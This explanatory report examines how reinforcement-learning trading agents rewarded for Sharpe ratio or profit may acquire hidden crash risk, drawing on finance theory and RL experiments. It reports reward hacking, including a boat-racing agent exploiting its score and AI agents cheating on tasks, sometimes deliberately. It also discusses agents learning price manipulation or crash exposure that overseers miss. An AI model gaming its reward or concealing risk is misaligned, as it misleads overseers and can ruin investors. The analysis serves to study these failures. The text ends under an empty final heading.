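# Hidden tail risk in AI trading strategies that optimise returns

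## What is hidden tail risk, and how could a learning system acquire it?

Tail risk is the risk of rare, very large losses. It is named after the thin left end, or tail, of a chart of an investment's possible returns, where the worst outcomes lie. The risk is hidden when it barely affects the usual measures of performance, so that a strategy looks safe for years and then loses much of its money in weeks. Economists have long studied this problem in human fund managers. Trading systems that learn from data may have it too, because developers train and judge them by much the same measures.

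The standard illustration is Capital Decimation Partners, a hypothetical fund in Lo's (2001) *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*. Lo simulated the fund by applying one simple strategy to actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. Its record looks much better than that of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies' shares.

| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
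|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

The fund made money in every calendar year. Its worst month was August 1998, when Russia's debt default led investors to sell risky assets, and it lost another 16.2% in September. It then gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November, and finished the year up 87.3%, against 24.5% for the index. An investor reading this record in early 2000 would probably have concluded that the manager was very skilled and had already come through a crisis.

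The strategy was to sell put options, which needed no skill. A put option pays its holder if an asset falls below a set price, called the strike. Buyers use puts as insurance, while the seller collects a premium at the start and bears the loss if the asset falls below the strike. The fund started with $10 million. Each month it sold as many puts on the S&P 500 as its capital and the exchange's collateral rules allowed, with strikes about 7% below the index and up to three months to expiry.

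In its first trade, on 20 December 1991, the fund sold 2,300 puts with a strike of 360 at a price of $4.625, when the index was at 387.04. Each contract covers 100 units of the index, so the premiums came to about $1.06 million. By expiry in March 1992 the index stood at 411.30, the puts were worthless and the fund kept the premiums. If the index had instead fallen 20% by expiry, to about 310, the fund would have owed the buyers roughly 50 points on every contract, or $11.6 million, which is more than its capital and the premiums combined. The index had fallen by about 20% in a single day in October 1987. The economist James Hamilton pointed out on his blog Econbrowser that anyone who uses this strategy for long enough eventually loses everything.

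Selling puts can be a legitimate business. As Lo noted, catastrophe reinsurers also sell protection against rare disasters, but they know what they are selling and set their reserves accordingly. Investors in Capital Decimation Partners would have seen only monthly returns, which would not have shown the risk.

### What the usual measures miss

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns, which measures how widely they spread around their average. With a Treasury bill rate of about 0.4% a month, the fund's monthly ratio is (3.7 − 0.4)/5.8, or 0.57. Multiplying by √12 gives an annual ratio of 1.97, close to Lo's figure. The ratio's weak point is the standard deviation, which does not distinguish extreme gains from extreme losses and does not reflect losses that have not happened yet.

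Skew measures that lopsidedness. A return pattern of many small gains and a few large losses has negative skew. A sold put has it by construction, because the seller can never earn more than the premium, while the loss keeps growing as the index falls. Yet an analyst who checked the fund's 96 monthly returns for negative skew would have found a slightly positive figure, about +0.26, because the rebound in the autumn of 1998 was even larger than the losses before it.

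Risk managers more often rely on value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with a stated small probability over a stated period. A related measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which regulators call expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases. The two can give very different pictures of a put seller's risk, because VaR does not measure how far losses extend beyond its threshold. The worst 5% of Lo's 96 months is roughly the worst five. The fifth-worst month, a crude 95% VaR, was a loss of 2.8% for the fund and 5.3% for the index, which makes the fund look about half as risky as the index. The average of the five worst months, a crude CVaR, was a loss of 10.2% for the fund and 6.5% for the index, which makes the fund look about one and a half times as risky.

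CVaR is better, but it is limited by the same shortage of data. Suppose an analyst estimates the yearly probability p of a disaster by counting how often it occurred in T years. The standard error of that estimate is √(p(1 − p)/T). Lo calculates that if the true probability is 5%, the analyst needs 0.05 × 0.95/0.01² = 475 years of data to get a standard error of one percentage point.

Nobody has 475 years of relevant prices, so people judge strategies on short samples. Judging a strategy on a sample in which a rare loss happens not to occur is called the peso problem. The Mexican peso paid more interest than the dollar for years at a fixed exchange rate, which seemed to offer a profit without risk until the devaluation of 1976. Lo's eight years contained a bad summer but nothing like October 1987. If a crash large enough to ruin the fund has a 5% chance of happening in any year, the chance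 that an eight-year record contains no such crash is 0.95⁸, or about two in three.

### Reward functions and specification gaming

Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. At each step the system, or agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. After many thousands of rounds the agent has a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. The policy often consists of the weights of a neural network, so nobody can read it directly.

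For a trading agent, the observations are typically prices and current holdings, and the actions are purchases and sales. The developer influences what the agent learns mainly through the reward function, the rule that turns outcomes into a numerical reward. The reward might be the day's profit or a measure that adjusts profit for risk. *Trade-R1* (2026), a paper on training language models to make financial decisions, describes two earlier RL systems, FinRL and DeepTrader, as optimising risk-adjusted objectives. A developer's goal has no effect on the agent unless it is reflected in the reward function, the training data or the limits on trading.

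This gap between what developers want and what they write down causes specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many researchers call it reward hacking. In the best-known case, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress towards the finish. They assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely. Its boat caught fire and hit other boats, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

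Current AI agents still do this, but at very different rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, across 25 scenarios in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026).

Like the boat's score, the Sharpe ratio is a convenient number that usually goes up when things are going well. An investor wants to grow wealth without being ruined, but a developer who rewards an agent for its Sharpe ratio over a period of past prices is asking for something slightly different. An agent that learned to sell crash insurance would score very well over a period without a crash. Srivastava and Aryan (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, make this criticism of single-metric rewards in general, including the Sharpe ratio, and propose a weighted mix of four measures instead. Selling crash insurance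 counts as gaming the reward only if the developer did not want the exposure, so it would not be gaming if the developer had set out to earn the premiums and reserved capital for the claims.

Better training algorithms may not help. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a strong algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification, while a weaker one would miss it and end up closer to the intended behaviour. If that holds for trading, hidden tail risk should become more likely as the learning improves while the reward stays the same.

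### The hypothesis and its three links

The central hypothesis is that a trading system trained for steady profits or a high Sharpe ratio will tend to take positions that earn a little in most periods and lose heavily in a crash, and that the people running it will not discover this until the crash comes. This combines three claims: the reward favours such positions, training leads the system to take them, and the people running it don't notice the risk beforehand. Each claim could be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

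One can prove that the Sharpe ratio favours this shape of return under fairly general conditions. Economists have also developed theory about human managers. Foster and Young, in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, showed that managers with no superior information can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance. The problem remains substantial even if the scheme postpones payment, claws back bonuses or penalises poor results. Their earlier paper, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2008), described how a trader with no skill can use options to mimic a skilled trader's returns for an extended period. Raghuram Rajan argued in a 2005 speech, published by the IMF, that managers whose standing depends on beating their peers are drawn to concealed tail risks. He later called the resulting returns "fake alpha", alpha being the return a manager earns beyond what the risk would justify.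 *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, in the Journal of Finance, quotes his description of fake alpha as "appearing to create excess returns but actually taking on hidden tail risk."

These results should also apply to an RL agent whose reward depends only on returns, because such a reward function works like a pay scheme. However, a hedge fund manager can usually trade almost anything, whereas a developer decides which assets an agent may hold and how much it may borrow. An agent that can only buy shares with its own cash has far fewer ways to take on this exposure than one that can sell options.

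Whether training finds the exposure is an empirical question, because an optimum can exist without any learning algorithm reaching it, particularly in markets, where most of what an agent observes is noise. The closest result concerns a different kind of misbehaviour. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) simulates a market in which every trade moves the price, but doubling the size of a trade less than doubles the movement. A trader in such a market can profit just by moving the price with its own trades. The RL agent had 21 time steps and was not told how prices respond to trades. It had to start and finish with no holdings, so that it could not profit from simply owning a rising asset.

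At intermediate levels of random price movement, the agent found profitable manipulation even from limited data. It also outperformed a conventional method that had the correct model of the market but had to estimate its parameters. The conventional method did better when there was little random movement, and neither method found profitable manipulation when there was a lot. An agent can therefore learn a strategy that nobody described to it from reward alone, but only under some conditions. The experiment involved no crash risk, and the researchers had built a market where they knew manipulation would be profitable. Selling puts might be easier to learn than manipulation because it brings a reward in nearly every month, but this is a guess that only experiments offering agents this kind of position can test.

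Whether anyone notices the risk depends partly on what particular firms and regulators check. Developers usually test a trading system with a backtest, a simulation of the strategy on past market data, and judge the result by measures such as the Sharpe ratio. If neither the training years nor the test years contain a crash, the backtest will miss the same risk that training missed. Inspecting positions helps when the agent is openly selling options, but it helps less in general, since Lo's second hypothetical fund reproduced a sold put by trading only shares and cash. A firm that knows about this problem can run its agent through an artificial crash, and some presumably do. Even if every step in the argument holds in a simulator, that doesn't show whether any fund trading clients' money carries the exposure.

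A learning system can acquire hidden tail risk without any intent to deceive. With human managers, intent is often the issue. Lo called selling puts with strike prices far below the market a well-known trick of unscrupulous managers who want an impressive record quickly. An RL agent can arrive at the same positions without representing investors, crashes or concealment, because the algorithm makes actions that earned high rewards more likely. The boat in the lagoon was not hiding anything from its developers either, and Krakovna and colleagues attribute such cases to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

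However, MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes many cases from this year in which AI agents' cheating looks deliberate and premeditated, with reasoning about the exploit written out in the agents' working notes. A trading system built on a language model could conceivably leave similar evidence for a supervisor to find, but a network that maps prices directly to orders leaves none. As Tsaknaki and colleagues observe, regulators designed the rules on market abuse around human intent, and a search for intent in such a network would find nothing, however large the loss it was exposed to.

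## Why does maximising a Sharpe ratio favour rare, large losses?

The Sharpe ratio favours rare, large losses because of how it counts them, as a few lines of algebra show. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) derives the pattern of returns with the highest possible ratio when a manager can trade options freely. In the standard model of share prices, this pattern comes from a position that earns modest profits most of the time and loses heavily in a crash.

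### The position with the highest ratio

Suppose a period can end in one of several states, such as a crash, a normal market or a boom. Each state has a true probability p and a risk-neutral probability q, the probability that asset prices imply. Ignoring interest, q is today's price of a contract that pays $1 if the state occurs and nothing otherwise. For a crash, q is usually larger than p, because investors pay extra for money that arrives when they are losing it elsewhere.

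Let x be a position's excess return in each state, meaning its return above the risk-free rate. Borrowing finances the position, so its payoffs must be worth zero at market prices, which means that the sum of qx over all states is zero. Doubling the position doubles both its average excess return and its standard deviation, so the Sharpe ratio doesn't change. We can therefore fix the average at any positive value m and look for the position with the smallest variance. With the average fixed, this means minimising the sum of px².

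The method of Lagrange multipliers gives one condition for each state, px − λp + gq = 0, where λ and g are constants. Hence x = λ − g(q/p). Substituting this into the two constraints gives λ = m + g and g = m/S², so the best excess return in each state is

x = m + g(1 − q/p),

and the highest attainable Sharpe ratio, S, satisfies

S² = Σ q²/p − 1.

S is also the standard deviation of q/p. *Options Portfolio Selection* (Guasoni and Mayerhofer, 2020) reaches the same result from the Hansen–Jagannathan bound, an upper limit on the Sharpe ratio of any portfolio. If q equalled p in every state, that limit would be zero.

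The best return in a state thus depends only on q/p, the price of a claim relative to its probability. The position sells claims that are expensive by this measure and buys cheap ones. Variance does little to limit the selling when a state is rare, because each squared loss is weighted by its probability. A 20% loss with a probability of 2% adds about as much to the sum of px² as a 2.8% move in every period.

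An invented market with three states shows the size of the effect. A crash has a 2% probability, but insurance against it costs three times the expected payout. Both positions below earn an average excess return of 1% per period.

| | Crash | Normal | Boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability p | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Risk-neutral probability q | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| q/p | 3.00 | 1.03 | 0.70 |
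| Return with the highest Sharpe ratio | −19.3% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Best return if no crash loss is allowed | 0% | −2.8% | 15.7% |

The unrestricted position has a Sharpe ratio of 0.31 per period. Most of that comes from selling crash insurance. An agent that only sold the crash contract for 6 cents would earn 4 cents on average, with a standard deviation of 14 cents, for a ratio of 0.29. If a developer forbids any loss in a crash, the resulting position is safer, but it loses money in 78% of periods and its ratio is only 0.14, less than half that of the unrestricted position.

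### Reshaping returns at fair prices

The crash insurance in that market is overpriced, which may explain some of the effect. Goetzmann and colleagues instead assumed Black–Scholes prices, under which an option costs the same as reproducing its payoff by trading the index and cash. Their index had an expected return of 15% a year and a volatility of 15%, and the interest rate was 5%, which gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.631.

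An investor who holds the index can raise the Sharpe ratio to 0.731 by selling 0.843 call options per unit held, with a strike about 1% above the market. (A call pays when the index rises above a set price, called the strike.) Selling 5.36 puts at the same strike has the same effect. Selling 2.58 puts struck 12% below the market and 0.77 calls struck 12% above it gives 0.743, the highest ratio possible with two kinds of option. No combination of options can raise the ratio above 0.748.

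The two-option position moves one for one with the index between the two strikes. Below the lower strike, it loses about 3.6 points for every further point the index falls. The theoretical optimum has a similar shape, with a cap on gains but no limit on losses. Its skewness is −2.66, compared with +0.46 for the index, and it beats the index only when the index returns between about −4% and 25%.

This reshaping raises the annual Sharpe ratio by only 19% and makes the left tail much worse. Over shorter periods the gain almost vanishes. On monthly returns, the index has a ratio of 0.192 and the best possible position has 0.194. Lo's put-selling fund had nearly twice the Sharpe ratio of the S&P 500 on monthly returns, and reshaping at fair prices can explain almost none of that difference.

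The long left tail depends on the assumed distribution of index returns. In the standard lognormal model, q/p keeps rising as the index falls further, so the best position loses more and more. Goetzmann and colleagues also tried a log-Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails. With this distribution, q/p levels off beyond a certain point on each side, so further falls or rises in the index don't change the best position's return. Whether a Sharpe maximiser should accept extreme losses therefore depends on how the market prices the deepest crashes relative to their true probability, which nobody can estimate well.

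An agent that trades several assets can have a high Sharpe ratio without selling options on all of them. Guasoni and Mayerhofer show that the best portfolio may buy options on some assets to hedge the options it sells on others, even if options on every asset imply more volatility than the investor expects.

### Earning a premium for crash risk

Selling options becomes much more attractive when buyers pay more than the fair price, as they usually have. *Performance maximization of actively managed funds* (Guasoni, Huberman and Wang, 2011) calculates the difference using the appraisal ratio, which is the Sharpe ratio of a fund after hedging out its exposure to a benchmark such as the S&P 500. When options trade at Black–Scholes prices, a manager with no forecasting ability can achieve a monthly appraisal ratio of at most about 0.013 against that index, and an evaluator would need 1,803 years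 of monthly returns to distinguish this from luck.

Between 1990 and 2005, however, option prices implied an average volatility of 19% for the index, while its actual volatility was 16%. By the paper's formula, that gap gives a monthly ratio of about 0.42, which is high enough to produce a statistically significant result in less than two years. This overstates what a seller could have earned, because the model holds volatility constant and makes a day like the 1987 crash practically impossible. An agent trained on historical prices faces the same statistics as the evaluator, so it would have almost no signal to learn from if options were fairly priced, but a strong one if they carried a premium of a few points of volatility.

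There is good evidence that investors earn a premium for taking this kind of risk in many markets, not just options. In *Risk Premia*, Lempérière, Deremble and colleagues (2014) compared strategies in shares, bonds, currencies, credit and options. They sorted each strategy's returns by size, regardless of sign, and added them up from smallest to largest. If the small moves are mostly gains and the large ones mostly losses, the running total rises and then drops sharply. For American shares since 1928, with positions scaled to keep risk steady, the largest 5% of daily moves wiped out half of what the other 95% had earned.

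From these curves they derived a measure of skew, ζ*, which is less sensitive to a few extreme days than the usual measure. Most of the strategies fell roughly on the line S ≈ 1/3 − ζ*/4, so each additional unit of negative skew went with an annual Sharpe ratio about 0.25 higher. Volatility explained much less. *Trends and Risk Premia* (2017) fitted the same kind of line to hedged option strangles, which pair a put with a call, and found a somewhat flatter slope of about 0.17. On a smaller scale, *Portfolio Optimization under Heavy Tails and Asymmetric Volatility* (2026) found that portfolios of Taiwan-exposed funds generally had lower Sharpe ratios when they put more emphasis on controlling tail risk.

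Trend following, which buys assets that have been rising and sells those that have been falling, is the clear exception. It had both a positive Sharpe ratio and positive skew in Lempérière and colleagues' data. A trading agent that looks for a high Sharpe ratio could therefore find a strategy like this instead, so a high ratio alone does not prove hidden crash risk.

### Judging on a record without a crash

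The largest distortion comes from the peso problem, which, unlike fair-price reshaping or a crash premium, requires someone to be mistaken about the odds.

Suppose a strategy gains 1% a month with a probability of 98% and loses 49% otherwise, with random noise of 1% a month on top. Its average return is 0.98 × 1% − 0.02 × 49%, which is zero, so its true Sharpe ratio is also zero. The chance that 36 months contain no crash is 0.98³⁶, or 48%. In such a record, the average return and the standard deviation are both about 1% a month, so the annual Sharpe ratio is √12, or nearly 3.5. The usual t-statistic is around 6, so a significance test would strongly indicate a positive average return even though the true average is zero. A record with exactly one crash has an annual Sharpe ratio of about −0.16.

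If the data contain no crash, the estimated probability p of that state is zero while its price q is still positive, so q²/p is infinite. Selling crash insurance then appears to earn money without risk, and the estimated optimum is to sell as much as possible. Even the position in the three-state table, which someone who knew the true odds would choose, has a Sharpe ratio of about 1.06 over periods without a crash, more than three times its true value. Testing many strategies and keeping the best makes the problem worse, because the strategies whose crash has not happened yet rank highest.

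In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) describe the general problem that a sample from a negatively skewed distribution can hide the true average. If losses follow the power law behind the "80/20" rule, more than 90% of observations are better than the true average, so a typical short sample makes the average look better than it is. Goetzmann and colleagues conjectured that the peso problem may be everywhere in an industry that rewards high Sharpe ratios.

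Short records are unreliable even for strategies with no hidden crash. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (2026) simulated trading over a three-year horizon and found that allowing for a realistic error in the estimated Sharpe ratio raised the near-worst maximum loss to 1.48 times that of a benchmark with normally distributed returns. This effect was larger than any difference between the trading styles in the study. Ordinary estimation error can make a strategy look better or worse than it is, whereas a crash missing from the record always makes it look better.

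### Raising the stakes after losses

A manager can also raise the Sharpe ratio by changing behaviour partway through a measurement period. Goetzmann and colleagues considered a manager who already has some results and wants the highest ratio for the whole period. If the average excess return so far is zero or negative, the manager should use as much leverage as possible, because larger positions give the remaining returns more weight relative to the earlier ones.

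Suppose that 40% of the way through the period, a manager has an average excess return of −2% with a standard deviation of 15%, and the best available strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6. If the manager aims for an average excess return of 10% over the rest of the period, the expected Sharpe ratio for the whole period is about 0.30. Doubling the position raises it to 0.38, and further leverage brings it closer to a limit of 0.43. This limit is the same however large the earlier losses were, so the Sharpe ratio gives a manager who has lost money no reason to be careful.

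The advice reverses after good results. A manager who has averaged 14% with the same standard deviation should then aim for only about 8%, because higher returns would increase the standard deviation enough to lower the Sharpe ratio. *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* finds the same pattern in a model of continuous trading. It also finds that managers who focus on their short-term ratio significantly harm investors with longer horizons.

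Guasoni and colleagues discuss a five-year simulation in which a manager varied exposure to an index between half and one and a half times its normal level, depending on past results. The average Sharpe ratio was 0.673, against 0.6 for holding the index. This gain can look like skill, but the highest alpha obtainable this way falls with the square root of the horizon.

Human managers do not all follow this rule. Kazemi and Li found in *Compensation Option, Managerial Incentives and Risk-Shifting in Hedge Funds* that hedge fund managers raised volatility when their results were too poor to earn a performance fee, but managers of small, young or less liquid funds did not. In the model in *The economics of hedge funds*, even a manager who is indifferent to risk cuts leverage after losses to improve the fund's chances of survival. An RL agent has that incentive only if the developer makes the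 reward penalise failure. But the agent can raise its stakes in response to losses only if its observations include some information about its past results.

### Plain profit and alpha as rewards

Rewarding profit alone, instead of the Sharpe ratio, removes the preference for smooth returns, but the agent's best strategy then depends heavily on how much it may borrow. In the three-state market, an agent limited to its own cash would do best by buying the boom contract, which costs 14 cents and pays $1 with a probability of 20%. The average profit is 43% of the stake, although the agent loses the whole stake in four periods out of five. Selling crash contracts with the full $1 held in reserve earns only about 4% on the agent's own money. But if a broker requires only 5 cents of collateral per crash contract, the average profit from selling them is 80% of the collateral, which makes selling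 them the better strategy.

Alpha has the same weakness. Guasoni and colleagues measure it as the part of a fund's average return that no fixed mix of the benchmarks would have produced. Doubling a position with positive alpha doubles the alpha, so an agent rewarded for alpha would keep borrowing until it hit a limit. If the limit is on the standard deviation of the return after hedging out the benchmark, the agent should choose the strategy with the highest appraisal ratio, which is the Sharpe ratio of that hedged return. When the benchmark is a single index, the best strategy is to hold the index and sell options on it, with more puts than calls and more puts at strikes further below the market.

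How an evaluation treats ruin can matter more than which measure it uses. Brookings' *Hedge Fund Wizards* imagines an unskilled manager called Oz who raises $100 million and finds an event with market odds of 9 to 1 against. For 10 cents each, he sells 110 million contracts that pay $1 if the event occurs. The $11 million in premiums plus the original capital would cover every claim. If the odds are right, the average profit is 0.9 × $11 million − 0.1 × $99 million, or zero. Yet nine times out of ten the fund gains 11%, and Oz collects 2% of assets plus a fifth of any return above his benchmark.

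Taleb and Sandis put this into a formula. If a manager receives a share k of each gain until the first loss ends the game, the expected pay over a long horizon is roughly

k × (average gain) × F/(1 − F),

where F is the probability of a gain in each period. The size of the loss does not appear. Leaving out the noise, the strategy that gains 1% with a probability of 98% and otherwise loses 49% pays the manager 49% × k. A coin flip that gains or loses 7% has the same average return and the same standard deviation, but pays only 7% × k. If investors also add money after each success, the incentive becomes stronger still.

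A trading simulator can accidentally recreate this pay scheme. If an episode ends when the account fails and the reward omits the final loss, an agent trained purely on profit has the same incentive as Oz. Including the full loss in the reward removes that flaw, but only when the loss occurs in training. Given Foster and Young's result on pay schemes, a developer who wants to rule out this kind of strategy also needs to examine the agent's positions.

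## What do reinforcement-learning traders learn under different rewards?

Developers have rewarded trading agents for profit, for growth in the logarithm of wealth, for the Sharpe ratio, for avoiding losses and for mixtures of these. All these rewards depend on returns during training, so none of them penalises an agent for exposure to a crash that the training data lack. They differ in which other exposures they penalise only lightly. What an agent learns also depends heavily on what it may trade.

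### Profit and log wealth

In *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, Moody and Saffell described profit as the simplest and most natural objective for a trader who does not mind risk. Under this reward, a 20% loss cancels twenty gains of 1%, and the trader is not penalised for volatility.

A log-wealth reward is the change in the logarithm of the account's value at each step. For small returns, this is almost the same as profit. For larger losses, the penalty grows faster than the loss itself, and it has no limit as the loss approaches 100%. The reward therefore strongly discourages ruin but does much less to discourage rare losses of moderate size.

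Suppose a strategy earns 1% every month. The agent can add an exposure that earns another 0.5% in ordinary months but turns a crash month into a 20% loss. An agent rewarded for profit should add the exposure if fewer than one month in 43 is a crash month. If the agent is rewarded for log wealth instead, the threshold is one in 48, which is only slightly stricter.

### The differential Sharpe ratio

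The Sharpe ratio is hard to use as a reward because it describes a whole period, while an RL algorithm needs a reward at every step. Moody and Saffell solved this with the differential Sharpe ratio, which measures how much the latest return changes a running Sharpe ratio.

Let A be a running average of the agent's returns and B a running average of their squares. Ignoring the risk-free rate, the running Sharpe ratio is A/σ, where σ = √(B − A²). When a new return R arrives, A moves by η(R − A) and B moves by η(R² − B), where η is a small number that controls how fast old returns fade. The reward is the derivative of A/σ with respect to η, taken at η = 0. Nawathe, Panguluri and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization*, go through the calculus, which gives

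D = [B(R − A) − ½A(R² − B)]/σ³.

Multiplying out the brackets turns this into a quadratic in the new return:

D = (BR − ½AR² − ½AB)/σ³.

The slope of the reward with respect to the latest return R is (B − AR)/σ³, where A is the average return, B is the average squared return and σ is the standard deviation. If A is positive, the reward rises with R up to R = B/A and falls beyond that. For an agent that has averaged 1% a month with a standard deviation of 2%, B is 0.0005, so the reward starts to fall once a month's gain exceeds 5%.

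| Return this month | Differential Sharpe reward |
|---|---|
| −20% | −37.8 |
| 0% | −0.3 |
| 1% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 1.25 |
| 10% | −0.3 |
| 20% | −12.8 |

A 10% gain in a month earns the same reward as no return, and a 20% gain earns the same as a 10% loss. Crash insurance loses a little in most months and occasionally pays out a lot, so an agent that buys it scores badly both when it loses money and when it pays out.

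The Sharpe reward heavily penalises large losses that occur in training. With this reward, the agent in the earlier example should accept the extra exposure only if crash months are rarer than about one in 163, or one in nearly 14 years. The Sharpe reward can therefore discourage exposure to a crash much more than a profit reward does, provided the training data contain a crash. If they contain none, all three rewards favour the exposure, and only the Sharpe reward also discourages the agent from holding a position that would make a large gain in a crash.

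When the running average is negative, the formula can reward a large loss. If the agent has averaged −1% with the same standard deviation, a 20% loss earns a reward of +12.8 because it increases σ proportionally more than it worsens the average. This is a step-by-step version of Goetzmann and colleagues' result that a manager with poor results should raise leverage.

### Rewards that target losses

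An obvious fix is to stop counting gains as risk. The Sortino ratio does this by dividing the average return by the downside deviation, which is the root mean square of returns with gains counted as zero. *Agent Inspired Trading Using Recurrent Reinforcement Learning and LSTM Neural Networks* (2017) reports that Moody and colleagues also derived a step-by-step reward from a ratio of this type.

With the Sortino ratio as the reward, large gains no longer count against the agent, but the measure depends even more on the losses in the sample. The zero-return strategy from the previous section usually gains 1% a month but occasionally loses 49%. In a record without a crash, it has an annual Sharpe ratio of nearly 3.5 and an annual Sortino ratio of about 12.6.

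A drawdown penalty lowers the reward when the account falls below its earlier peak. This discourages an agent from holding a position through a slow decline, because the penalty builds up while there is still time to sell. It does much less to discourage a position that can lose everything in one jump, because there is no drawdown to penalise until the jump happens.

Srivastava and Aryan's composite reward is

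w₁ × annual return − w₂ × downside deviation + w₃ × differential return + w₄ × Treynor ratio,

where the developer chooses the weights. The differential return is the average margin over a benchmark divided by beta, and the Treynor ratio is the return above the risk-free rate divided by beta. Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, so halving it doubles both terms. A put sold far below the market barely responds to the index in calm times and has a low beta until a crash begins. The paper keeps the terms bounded by assuming a beta that typically lies between 0.3 and 3, but an option seller's measured beta can easily fall below that.

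In tests on daily share prices with a trading cost of 0.1%, the agent reached a peak gain of 42% on Nvidia, with a maximum drawdown of 8%. Competing strategies from a trading platform reached at most 38%, with drawdowns of up to 15%. On Costco, the agent's peak gain was 22%, compared with 20% for the competing strategies. Srivastava and Aryan don't report results for an otherwise identical agent trained on a single measure, so these results can't show what the composite reward contributed.

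### Agents limited to shares

Moody and Saffell tested the differential Sharpe ratio on the S&P 500. For each year from 1970 to 1994, they retrained their agents on the previous 20 years of monthly data and let them trade the index against Treasury bills, at a cost of 0.5% per trade. Trading on the majority vote of 30 agents produced an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.34 for holding the index. A second group of agents achieved 0.63 using Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action.

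Both groups avoided the index's large losses in 1974 and 1987 by betting against it, and Moody and Saffell attribute much of the long-term success to avoiding periods like these. This is nearly the opposite of selling crash insurance, but the agents had no way to sell it because they could only hold a fixed position for or against the index, or stay out.

Nawathe and colleagues compared the differential Sharpe ratio with profit as a reward. Their agents divided money among the shares in the S&P 100, training on data from 2010 to 2017 and being tested on 2018 and 2019. Combining three types of neural network with three sets of input data gave nine pairs of agents, and the two agents in each pair differed only in their reward. In seven of the nine pairs, the agent trained on profit had the higher Sharpe ratio in the test. Nawathe and colleagues conclude that the Sharpe reward is harder to learn.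 However, their printed formula for updating B, the moving average of squared returns, has R where it should have R². If their code had the same error, the agents were not trained on the differential Sharpe ratio.

The choice of reward made little difference to losses in the market decline of late 2018. The maximum drawdown averaged 19.9% for the Sharpe-trained agents and 19.5% for the profit-trained ones, compared with 19.8% for the S&P 500.

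Neither paper reports the skew of its agents' returns. A rough substitute is the Sortino ratio divided by the Sharpe ratio, which falls when losses make up more of the spread in returns. In Nawathe and colleagues' test results, it averages 1.21 under the Sharpe reward and 1.22 under the profit reward, so there is no meaningful difference. A direct test of the hypothesis would reward an options-trading agent for its Sharpe ratio, then measure the skew of its returns and its losses in a crash. Moody and Saffell, Nawathe and colleagues, and Srivastava and Aryan did not run this test, so their results provide little evidence about what a Sharpe reward does when an agent can trade crash insurance.

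An agent limited to shares can still concentrate its money in those that rose most smoothly in training. One of Nawathe and colleagues' benchmarks did this by putting everything into the share with the best Sharpe ratio from 2010 to 2017. In the test, it had a Sharpe ratio of 0.48 and a maximum drawdown of 21.0%, compared with 0.60 and 19.8% for buying equal amounts of every share.

### Borrowing and adding to losing positions

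Leverage and changes in position size can produce returns like an option seller's without any options. Suppose a gambler bets $1 on a fair coin, doubles the bet after every loss, and stops after a win or six losses in a row. The gambler has a 63/64 chance of winning $1 and a 1/64 chance of losing $63. A trader who keeps adding to a losing position takes a similar gamble, and will make mostly small gains in a market that usually recovers.

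Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, gave an agent this option. The agent traded euros against dollars on hourly prices from January 2022 to January 2025. It could use leverage of up to 30 times, at which a 3.3% move against it would wipe out the account. Saidd compared four versions of the agent with different permissions.

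| The agent may add to | Total return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| No positions | −16.5% | 16.7% |
| Winning positions | −2.5% | 5.7% |
| Losing positions | 8.9% | 4.6% |
| Both | 13.1% | 6.8% |

The version that could add only to losing positions had the smallest drawdown, and it earned far more than the version that could add only to winners. A doubling strategy should show the same pattern until it hits a bad run. But the evidence is weak, because Saidd measured everything on the training data with a single random seed, so the differences could be noise.

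Saidd also trained agents on seven rewards, from a simple profit signal to a mix of eleven components. The Sharpe ratio was 0.41 under the simplest reward and 0.77 under the full one, but it rose and fell in between. In the full reward, the penalty for adding to losing positions has more than twice the weight of the penalty for adding to winners. Even so, the agent trained on it added to losing positions more than the other six agents did, to an average depth of 0.169 compared with 0.121 under the simplest reward.

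The action space affected the Sharpe ratio more than the reward did. Under the full reward, an agent that could only hold, go long or go short had a ratio of 2.43 and a return of 33%, while the agent with all ten actions had a ratio of 0.77 and a return of 57%.

Saidd clips the reward, so even if extreme losses occur in training, the agent's penalty for them is no larger than for a loss at a fixed bound. Clipping stabilises learning by preventing a few extreme steps from dominating it, but those steps matter most for tail risk.

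### Hedging agents that learn to speculate

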